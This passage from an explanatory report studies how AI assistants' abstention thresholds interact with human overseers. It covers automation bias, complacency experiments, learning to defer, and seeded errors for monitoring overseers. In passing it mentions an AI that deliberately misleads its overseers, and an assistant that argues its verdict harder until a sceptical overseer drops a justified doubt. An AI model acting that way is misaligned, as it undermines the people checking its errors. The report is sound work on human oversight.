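People who haven't seen how often an assistant makes mistakes might also trust its remaining answers more, because they assume it would have declined if it were unsure. Experiments on news headlines show a similar inference. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people a mixture of true and false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people rated the unmarked ones as more accurate than a comparison group that saw no warnings did. In a second experiment,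 with 1,568 people, those who saw warnings would consider sharing about 36% of the unmarked false headlines, compared with 30% in the group without warnings.

The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true. An unmarked headline then no longer seemed to have passed a check, and people would consider sharing only about 27% of the unmarked false ones.

An overseer has better grounds for this inference than the headline readers had. Fact-checkers had not examined the unmarked headlines, but the assistant has assessed every claim it answers, and its remaining verdicts are more accurate. The overseer may still overestimate the improvement. Suppose an overseer knows the assistant would get 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong and believes that its declines remove 90 of these errors. They will expect 10 errors in the remaining 800 verdicts, or 1.25%, when there are actually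 40, or 5%. If checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 2%, as in the earlier example, this overseer will stop checking and miss all 40 errors.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign of this inference, but the declines in their experiment did not make the remaining answers any more accurate.

#### Breast scans that AI marks as normal

In breast screening, some AI systems mark only the scans they are confident about. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which would make this arrangement risky.

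*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) studied such a system in Germany with more than 460,000 women. Two radiologists read each scan and could choose whether to use the AI. It marked many scans as normal, left others unmarked, and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to pass a scan it had rated highly suspicious.

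Radiologists read the scans marked normal much faster, but they did not accept the mark automatically. They sent about 8,000 of these scans to a joint review, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses, compared with about 200 from the alerts. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it.

Most scans marked normal are easy, so reading them faster is not necessarily careless. The higher detection rate also suggests that any loss from quick reading was smaller than the gain from the rest of the system. But these figures would not include cancers that both radiologists missed on scans marked normal. The system's alerts also gave radiologists a second chance, which an assistant that only declines doesn't provide.

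### Learning without feedback

People can adjust to how rare errors are only if they find out about them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people adjust. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

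The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, this conversation covered a question that students felt unsure about. In the third, it covered a question they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
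| Unsure, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and right, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, they relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no measurable difference to their reliance, and almost half of the students in the third experiment gave up a right answer on the advice of an assistant that had always been wrong. Students in the second experiment rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one, but they relied on it just as much.

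Trust in the assistant tended to be high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as the assistant proved reliable. In a fourth experiment, which included feedback, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

These results weaken the idea that rare errors gradually make people careless. People who can't distinguish an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong are unlikely to notice errors falling from 10% to 5%. They would rely on the assistant's answers about as much whether or not it declined some questions, though they might rely on them too much in both cases. Declining would then reduce the number of errors people accept without making them more likely to accept any given error.

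However, the students couldn't look anything up, and the assistant was trying to persuade them. An overseer who has the sources can get feedback by checking verdicts against them. Someone who checks one verdict in ten will find about four errors in the 800 verdicts, compared with ten if the assistant had answered all 1,000 claims. If they then check less often, they will find fewer errors and see even less reason to check.

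Settling a claim that the assistant declined to judge gives the overseer no evidence about whether the assistant's verdicts on other claims were right.

### AI help for human raters

Human raters who check model output for AI developers do much the same work as the overseer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, proposes giving these raters AI assistance. It warns that raters might always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation, which could remove the benefit of involving a person. It also describes combining ratings that people and AI make separately.

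*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of assistance for raters judging whether sentences were factually accurate. It analysed the cases a combined system would leave to people, where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. When raters saw the AI's judgement with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the cases it got wrong, whether or not they also saw its confidence. Search results alone did not help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, and neither did a debate about the sentence. Raters may have ignored both.

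Raters therefore relied too much on judgements that an assistant that can decline to answer would have withheld, although no form of assistance got them to accept every correct one.

People may also notice a problem in an AI's answer and not act on it. In *EduPanel*, experts changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's assessment contained a planted error, and in 17% where it was correct. They often disagreed with a bad assessment without revising their own rating. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Some of the people who relied on the chatbot most hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but then accepted the misinformation. Those who relied on it least tended to read the task carefully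 first and edit what they pasted.

### Whether interruptions keep people alert

Declines might also make people check the remaining answers more, by interrupting the routine of accepting them. The evidence comes from research on complacency, which means poor monitoring of automation that usually works.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit while automation watched four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes, and people had to correct the malfunctions that the automation missed. For some people, the automation caught 14 of the 16 in every ten-minute period, and for others it caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

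From the second ten minutes onwards, people with the alternating automation caught significantly more of its misses, and their detection rate soon passed 80%. The rate stayed low for people with constant automation. It made no measurable difference whether the constant automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes or seven. This suggests that the automation's predictability mattered more than how rarely it missed malfunctions, although the groups were too small to rule out an effect of rarity.

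*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) confirmed the main result in a larger experiment with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, those using automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses. But when people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the misses very efficiently with either kind of automation. An overseer who only reviews claims may therefore be less prone to complacency than one who also answers emails and writes the report's summary.

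Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, then tested whether a period of manual work would help people notice automation failures. Everyone was poor at detecting them during the first 40 minutes with automation. The researchers then gave some people the engine-monitoring task for ten minutes before returning it to the automation. These people later caught significantly more failures than those whose automation had run without a break. This worked whether everyone in a group got the task back or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

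An overseer with 200 declined claims also does part of the work by hand. Opening sources for those claims may keep the overseer in the habit of checking and make it easier to open one when a verdict seems doubtful. But the manual period in the experiment covered every gauge reading, easy or hard, while a decline marks a particular claim as difficult, so people may learn to be attentive only when they see a decline. To match the experiment more closely, the assistant could periodically withhold its verdicts on a run of ordinary claims, however confident it is.

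Declines also leave less time for checking the answers that are given. Suppose the overseer has eight hours for all 1,000 claims. If the assistant always answers, the overseer has 29 seconds to check each verdict. If the assistant declines 200 claims and each takes the overseer two minutes, only 80 minutes remain for the other 800, or six seconds each. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may accept a model's output without proper checking when a task demands more than they can process. This overseer needs more time or fewer declines, and reminders to stay vigilant would not help.

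## Choosing an abstention threshold when people react to it

The usual rule for setting an abstention threshold comes from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which is about pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. The rule weighs the penalty for a wrong answer against a fixed penalty for declining. But when a person takes over the declined cases, the penalty for declining depends on how well that person decides them, which may in turn depend on the threshold.

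### Chow's rule

Let p be the chance that the assistant's answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer and D the cost of a decline. A right answer costs nothing. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, so the assistant should answer when

(1 − p) × L < D, or equivalently p > 1 − D/L.

If a wrong answer costs $10 and a decline costs $2, the cut-off for answering is a 1 − 2/10 = 80% chance of being right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected cost of $3, so declining is cheaper, while at 90% the expected cost is $1 and answering is cheaper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same ratio to show that the assistant only needs to determine whether the probability is above 80%, not its exact value.

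The penalties for a wrong answer and for declining can differ between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the rule in which the penalty for declining varies with the case. In a medical report, a wrong drug dose might be 50 times as bad as a decline, which gives a cut-off of 98%. A wrong publication date might be only four times as bad, which gives 75%.

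The harm from a wrong answer can also depend on the verdict. Suppose that approving an unsupported claim does ten times as much harm as rejecting a supported one, and that declining does half as much harm as a wrong rejection. The assistant should then return "supported" only when it is more than 95% sure, but "not supported" whenever it is more than 50% sure. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also recommends a separate threshold for each class, but its reason is that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors. For example, an assistant may be overconfident about only one kind of verdict.

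Some developers set a threshold without considering how much harm declines and errors do. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common training scheme, which uses the same scoring rule as the AA-Omniscience benchmark, fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. That would suit an overseer only if a decline were half as bad as an error.

### Adding the overseer to the calculation

When an overseer settles the claims the assistant declines, each decline takes some of their time and sometimes leads to a mistake. If we ignore the time, and the overseer accepts every verdict the assistant gives, the assistant should answer whenever p, its probability of being right, is greater than a, the overseer's accuracy on a claim the assistant declines.

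An overseer who checks verdicts changes this calculation. If they catch a share k of the wrong ones and never overturn a right one, the final decision on an answered claim is right with probability p + (1 − p) × k. The assistant should then answer when

p > (a − k) / (1 − k).

The assistant needs to decline less often when its overseer is better at catching errors. For an overseer who is right on 85% of declined claims, the abstention threshold is 85% if they check none of the assistant's answers and 75% if they catch 40% of its errors.

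Suppose that in the batch of 1,000 claims, the 100 verdicts with the lowest confidence include 40 errors, the next 100 include 20, and the next 100 include 15. The table shows how many final decisions are right at different numbers of declines if the overseer's accuracy on declined claims stays at 85%.

| Claims declined | Overseer accepts every verdict | Overseer catches 40% of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
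| 0 | 900 | 940 |
| 100 | 925 | 949 |
| 200 | 930 | 946 |
| 300 | 930 | 940 |

A developer who assumes that people accept every verdict would choose 200 or 300 declines. If the overseer catches 40% of the errors, 100 declines is better. The second 100 verdicts are 80% right as they stand and 88% right after the overseer's corrections, but the overseer would get only 85% of those claims right alone.

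Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, reached a similar conclusion about alarms in factories, cockpits and power plants. They modelled the automated monitor and the human operator as two imperfect detectors watching the same process, with partly overlapping information. Designers usually chose the alarm threshold that gave the monitor the best hit and false alarm rates on its own. In the model, this threshold was not the best one for the monitor and operator together, because their joint performance depended heavily on how the operator responded to alarms. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

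*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm that goes off at the faintest smoke. It detects more fires than a less sensitive alarm, but the cry-wolf effect may leave people less safe.

There is also a limit to how much a person and an aid can gain from each other. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best d′, or sensitivity, they can reach together when the aid gives only a yes-or-no signal. If the person and the aid use independent information, the best combined value is approximately

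√(d′ₚ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 × d′ₚ × d′ₐ),

where d′ₚ is the person's sensitivity and d′ₐ is the aid's. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. A person with a d′ of 1 gains almost nothing from an aid with 0.5, and adds almost nothing to an aid with 2.

The formula applies to an assistant that flags its doubtful verdicts but still shows them. In the batch, the assistant detects its own errors with a d′ of about 1.27. An overseer as good as the experts who reviewed the teaching assessments, with a d′ of 1.13, could reach at most about 1.57, and only by giving the flags exactly the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar found that people who trust a weak aid too much can do worse than they would alone, and that people who trust a strong aid too little can do worse than the aid alone. In the experiments they review, people usually adjusted their decisions to an aid's signals less than they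 should have.

### When the threshold changes behaviour

So far, the overseer's accuracy and catch rate have stayed the same at every threshold, but the experiments on declined cases and automation bias suggest that both will change. The next table compares an assistant that always answers with one that declines 200 claims, again assuming that the overseer never overturns a right verdict.

| | Wrong verdicts caught | Accuracy on declined claims | Right decisions |
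|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 40% | – | 900 + 40 = 940 |
| Declines 200, overseer unchanged | 40% | 85% | 760 + 16 + 170 = 946 |
| Declines 200, overseer reacts | 25% | 80% | 760 + 10 + 160 = 930 |

Declining adds six correct decisions if the overseer doesn't react to it. If they react as in the last row, the number of correct decisions is 16 lower than that, so declining does more harm than good. Ten of those 16 are lost to lower accuracy on declined claims and six to weaker checking.

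Declining 200 claims breaks even with always answering when

200 × a + 40 × k = 180.

If the overseer still catches 40% of the remaining errors, they need to be right on 82% of the declined claims. If they catch 25%, they need to be right on 85%. If they are right on only 80% of the declined claims, they would have to catch half of the remaining errors, which is a larger share than they caught when the assistant always answered.

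The margin is therefore only three percentage points of accuracy on the declined claims, which is about as large as the changes in accuracy in the experiments. Participants in the wildlife study were 3.5 points more accurate when they knew the AI had declined. The same gain here would raise the total from 946 to 953. The clinicians' treatment decisions were seven points less accurate when the AI withheld its score, though that difference could have been due to chance. The same drop here would lower the total to 932.

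A developer can also calculate the effect of a small change. If raising the threshold makes the assistant decline n more claims, the number of right decisions changes by approximately

n × [a − (p + (1 − p) × k)] + (change in a) × claims already declined + (change in k) × wrong verdicts still given.

The first term is the gain or loss on the newly declined claims, where p is the average chance that their withheld verdicts are right. The other two terms measure how people's reactions affect decisions on all the remaining claims. At 200 declines, each percentage-point drop in accuracy on the declined claims means two fewer right decisions, and each percentage-point drop in the catch rate means 0.4 fewer.

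If people react more strongly when the assistant declines more often, that is another reason to decline less. Suppose that 100 declines produce half the reaction of 200, so the overseer catches 32.5% of the errors and is right on 82.5% of the declined claims. The total is then 942, still slightly better than always answering. But this assumption is a guess, because most of the experiments compared a single abstention rate with none.

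### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured people's accuracy at each level of AI confidence and used the results to choose which cases to hand over. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, earned a bonus for each correct answer, and learned the right answer after each statement.

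The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, gave each statement a probability x of being true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of statements with an x of 0.8 were true. If the AI chose the more likely answer, it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is people's accuracy when they saw x. The AI should decide alone when its accuracy is higher than V(x). This is Chow's rule, with the person's chance of error as the penalty for declining.

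In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people got 62% right, compared with the 50% expected from the AI. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had always chosen the answer the AI rated more likely. They could see the AI's probability but overruled it too often. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own findings or beliefs, not to distrust of the AI.

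The second stage tested five arrangements on new participants, who judged 40 statements each. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided alone, which count as zero.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
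| AI if confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident; otherwise people, with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of the statements. Handing the uncertain cases to people raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about saved more than half of people's time. In this experiment, people who reviewed every statement with the AI's help did worse than the AI would have done alone.

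This qualifies the worked comparison, which assumed that the overseer never overturns a right verdict. If overseers overturn many right verdicts, having them review the AI's confident ones can do more harm than good. Removing that review also avoids careless checking, but then nobody catches the AI's confident errors, so the arrangement depends on its probabilities being accurate. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust their probabilities using thousands of statements with known answers, which the developer of a new assistant may not have.

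The participants were members of the public, so specialists might contribute more in cases where the AI is confident. The experiment also counted every error equally. An organisation that worries about a single catastrophic error, or about an AI that deliberately misleads its overseers, has reason to keep human review even if review lowers average accuracy.

The researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone got 86.4% of a sample of these statements right. The best policy would still hand 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people reviewed every statement and saw Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. Of the 20 apparent Sol errors the researchers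 checked, 12 were due to mistakes in the answer key or ambiguous statements.

### Whether to show the prediction on uncertain cases

Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Other experiments suggest that hiding it may be better. In the wildlife study, seeing the AI's guess lowered people's accuracy on the pictures it had declined to classify. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people with a more precise AI put in nearly 40% less effort, and overall accuracy was lower than with a less precise one. In an earlier study that Agarwal worked on, hiding the AI's prediction improved accuracy in some cases.

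Whether it is better to show people the AI's exact probabilities depends on the shape of V(x). Suppose the AI gives two statements probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If people see these figures, their average accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6), say 64%. If they learn only that half of such statements are true, their accuracy is V(0.5), which was 62% in the experiment, so showing the figures is better. But if a figure of 50% made people search so carefully that they got 68% right, hiding the exact figures would be better. Showing them is best if V(x) is convex (curved upwards), as it approximately was in this experiment.

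Effort may explain part of the difference between the studies. People in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. But most of this drop occurred on confident cases, which the best policy doesn't hand to people. When the AI's probability was between 0.25 and 0.75, showing it shortened the time by only about one second. In a task where people stop looking as soon as they see any prediction, hiding it could be better.

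The overlap between people's errors and the AI's also matters. In the wildlife study, the same pictures tended to be hard for both. But in the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), perhaps because people could search the web and the AI could not. The AI could therefore add something people didn't already know.

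The displays also differed. People can see from a probability of 55% that it deserves very little weight, but they can't judge how much weight to give a guess of "animal" from the label alone. Researchers could test how much this matters by showing one group a label and another group an accurate probability for the same declined cases.

An overseer and an assistant that read the same ambiguous source may well make the same mistakes, as in the wildlife study. This is a reason to hide the assistant's doubtful verdicts at least until the overseer has recorded a decision.

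### Policies that learn when to advise

A confidence threshold doesn't account for what the person knows. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, explain that the person may be just as inaccurate as the model on the cases where the model is least certain. It may help more to hand over cases where the model is more confident but the person is more accurate than the model.

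A method called learning to defer trains the system on people's decisions as well as the right answers. In the version that Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, one network makes predictions and another chooses whether the model or the person should decide each case. Training penalises the model's errors, the person's errors and each handover. The system can then learn, for example, that the person checks sales figures well but statistical claims poorly.

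Leitão and colleagues describe several obstacles to using the method. It needs human decisions on every training case, but a company that already hands over only uncertain cases has human decisions only on those, which in their fraud detection example might be 5% of purchases. The method also doesn't account for how many cases people have time to review, and people may change their behaviour after training ends. The model may also become useless on the cases it hands over, because it can specialise in the ones it keeps. An assistant trained this way could not offer a sensible hedged verdict when it declines.

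In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) train an algorithm to advise only when its advice is likely to help, and leave every decision to the person. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this approach than with advice given on a fixed schedule regardless of their own judgements. They also responded more positively to the advice.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, turn the same idea into a threshold on the value of information:

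value of information = chance of human error without the information − chance of human error with it.

If people on their own misjudge 20% of a certain kind of claim, but only 14% after seeing the assistant's verdict, showing the verdict reduces their error rate by six percentage points. If they misjudge 23% after seeing it, showing it raises their error rate by three points, and the assistant should hide it. When the system can show verdicts on only a limited share of cases, the best policy is to show them where doing so reduces errors most.

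The developer has to estimate people's error rates with and without the information, usually from different people deciding the same kind of case. If the estimates are poor, the policy can do worse than never showing the information, and Giacchetta and colleagues calculate a limit on how much worse. In two user studies, their policy matched or outperformed letting people choose when to see the information, depending on the task. People seemed to follow a prediction less when the system showed it automatically than when they asked for it, which may have reduced the policy's advantage.

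The calculation also assumes that a person's decision depends only on the information they have in that case. This rules out the reactions that make abstention thresholds hard to set, such as checking less because the assistant declined the previous ten claims. Agarwal and colleagues made and tested a related assumption, that V(x) stays the same when the policy changes. Four of the five results in their second stage were within 1.3 percentage points of the forecasts from the first, and the fifth was 1.6 points higher. This is encouraging, though it shows that people's responses were stable over a single session, not over months of work.

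### Different thresholds for different users

Novices and experts may need different abstention thresholds, but it is hard to predict which group needs the higher one. Gadala and colleagues illustrate this with collision alerts in cars. Novice drivers miss more dangers, which is a reason to give them a more sensitive alert. But that alert would also produce more false alarms, and novices may brake sharply in response.

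In one experiment, forty-seven people corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker that marked suspicious words, using either a more or a less sensitive setting. The better setting depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easier texts, more able users made 30% fewer errors with the more sensitive setting. People did not reliably prefer the setting that helped them most.

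There is reason not to leave the choice of threshold entirely to users. Meyer and Sheridan, in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that control over a threshold helps users only if they have the information and ability to set it correctly. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, people sorted products into intact and faulty ones, knowing how common faults were and the penalty for each kind of mistake. According to Gadala and colleagues' review, participants generally moved the threshold in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In another study cited in the review, people moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Setting an abstention threshold would be even harder for an overseer, because needless declines are difficult to see.

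Wolczynski and colleagues recommend adapting abstention to the user, because self-rated experts and other people reacted differently when the AI declined to answer. But their experiment did not compare thresholds, so it is weak evidence for giving confident people a higher threshold.

An assistant can also adapt to a person's current trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 decisions. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of the AI's wrong suggestions when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct suggestions when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

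Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give reasons for its suggestion when trust was below 5 and reasons to doubt it when trust was above 8. When the person and the AI disagreed, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Showing the same explanations every time helped less and sometimes made decisions worse. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

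These results come from groups of 20 or 30 people who learned the right answer after every decision. The researchers could not predict trust accurately from people's behaviour, so the assistant would have to keep asking people to rate their trust. An assistant that argues harder for its verdict whenever the overseer is sceptical could also persuade them to drop a justified doubt. Giving overseers reasons to doubt a verdict, or making them pause before accepting it, is safer when their job is to catch the AI's errors.

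### Settings and checks in deployment

An overseer's assistant can answer, hedge or decline. With the figures in the worked example, it would answer when its confidence is above 75%. Below that, a hedged verdict is worth showing if people decide better with it than without it. The assistant can decline when its verdict would be close to chance. Three levels are probably enough, since participants in the fact-checking experiment did as well with three probability levels as with exact figures.

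The cut-offs should be higher where errors do more harm, provided the overseer judges those claims well. If overseers are right on only 70% of dose claims, an assistant that declines those it is 80% confident about would replace its own answers with less accurate human decisions. The developer could instead improve the assistant or send the claims to a specialist.

To set and monitor the thresholds, the developer needs estimates of the quantities in the worked example.

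| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong verdicts caught | Add verdicts known to be wrong and count how many the overseer rejects |
| Right verdicts overturned | Have a second person review a random sample of rejected verdicts |
| Accuracy on declined claims | Have a second person review a random sample of the overseer's decisions |
| Needless declines | Store the withheld verdicts and grade a random sample |
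| Reactions to the threshold | Give different overseers different thresholds and compare all their decisions |

#### Seeded errors

A developer can't count the errors that overseers miss in ordinary work without checking everything again. The developer can count how many seeded errors they miss, because it knows where those errors are, and it can correct them before the report goes out. Seeded errors should resemble the assistant's confident mistakes, such as a figure taken from the wrong row, since obvious errors would make the overseer look too careful. They should also be rare, because a much higher error rate might make overseers more alert than usual. Adding ten to the 800 verdicts would raise the error rate from 5% to about 6%, but adding 100 would raise it to almost 16%.

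The main difficulty is that a developer needs about 150 seeded errors under each threshold to reliably distinguish a 40% catch rate from a 25% one. At ten errors per batch, that takes 15 batches per threshold, so most developers would have to combine results from several overseers.

#### Withheld answers

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) shows how to check for needless declines. The researchers compared each abstention with the answer the same model gave to that question when it reasoned step by step and could not abstain. With a threshold of 90%, eleven models using one of the researchers' methods declined 12.3% of questions on average. When the models had to answer these questions, they were wrong 31.3% of the time, which is close to the 30% in the hypothetical batch. By this measure, more than two thirds of the declines were needless.

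Stored verdicts also allow a direct comparison between the overseer and the assistant. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* defines the benefit of handing cases to people as their accuracy on those cases minus the accuracy of the withheld predictions. In the pessimistic version of the batch, the overseer is right on 80% of declined claims and the assistant would have been right on 70%, so the apparent benefit is ten percentage points.

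But this comparison leaves out the overseer's checking. If the assistant had shown those 200 verdicts and the overseer had caught 40% of the 60 errors, 164 decisions (82%) would have been right. Declining therefore lowered accuracy by two percentage points, even though the overseer was much better than the assistant alone. To detect such a loss, the developer has to show the verdict on a random sample of the claims that the assistant would otherwise decline, and compare the final decisions with those on the claims it does decline.

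When the withheld predictions are unavailable, the same framework compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. With a threshold of 80%, a developer could compare the overseer's final decisions on claims the assistant answered at 81% confidence with those on claims it declined at 79%. The claims should be about equally hard, so a difference in the overseer's accuracy shows whether to move the threshold. If the overseer is more accurate on the answered claims, a slightly lower threshold would help.

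#### Reactions across the whole batch

Comparing claims just above and just below the threshold can't show whether declines make an overseer less careful on other claims, because the overseer sees the same number of declines in both cases. To measure that, the developer has to assign different thresholds to different overseers, or to the same overseers in different weeks. Distinguishing 946 right decisions per 1,000 from 930 would take about 3,600 graded decisions under each threshold, and more if overseers differ greatly. A smaller organisation may be able to detect only larger effects, so it should be wary of choosing a threshold for a predicted gain of six decisions per 1,000.

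The developer should split the results by experience, confidence and type of claim, because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average, as they did for advice acceptance in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment. The abstention rate needs the same split, because *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) warns that assistants may decline more often for some groups of users, leaving those groups with worse service. It also warns that people may assume a model always abstains when it is unsure, so the developer should tell users how often the model's answers are still wrong.

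#### Disuse and unchecked acceptance

Overseers who are abandoning the assistant may open it less often, hide its verdicts, reject more of its correct verdicts or settle claims before it responds. Those who have stopped checking may accept verdicts within seconds, rarely open the sources and miss most of the seeded errors. They may also approve claims the assistant declined to judge just as quickly, which suggests they are not treating "cannot tell" as a request to check.

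None of these signs is conclusive. An expert may reject a verdict quickly because it is plainly wrong, and it may be reasonable to accept one quickly when the claim is copied word for word from its source. The agreement rate is particularly hard to interpret because it rises both when the assistant improves and when the overseer stops paying attention. If agreement rises while the overseer catches the same share of seeded errors, the assistant has probably improved. If agreement rises but the overseer catches a smaller share, lowering the threshold would give the overseer fewer declines but more wrong verdicts to catch, so the developer should first find out whether the overseer has enough time to check verdicts.
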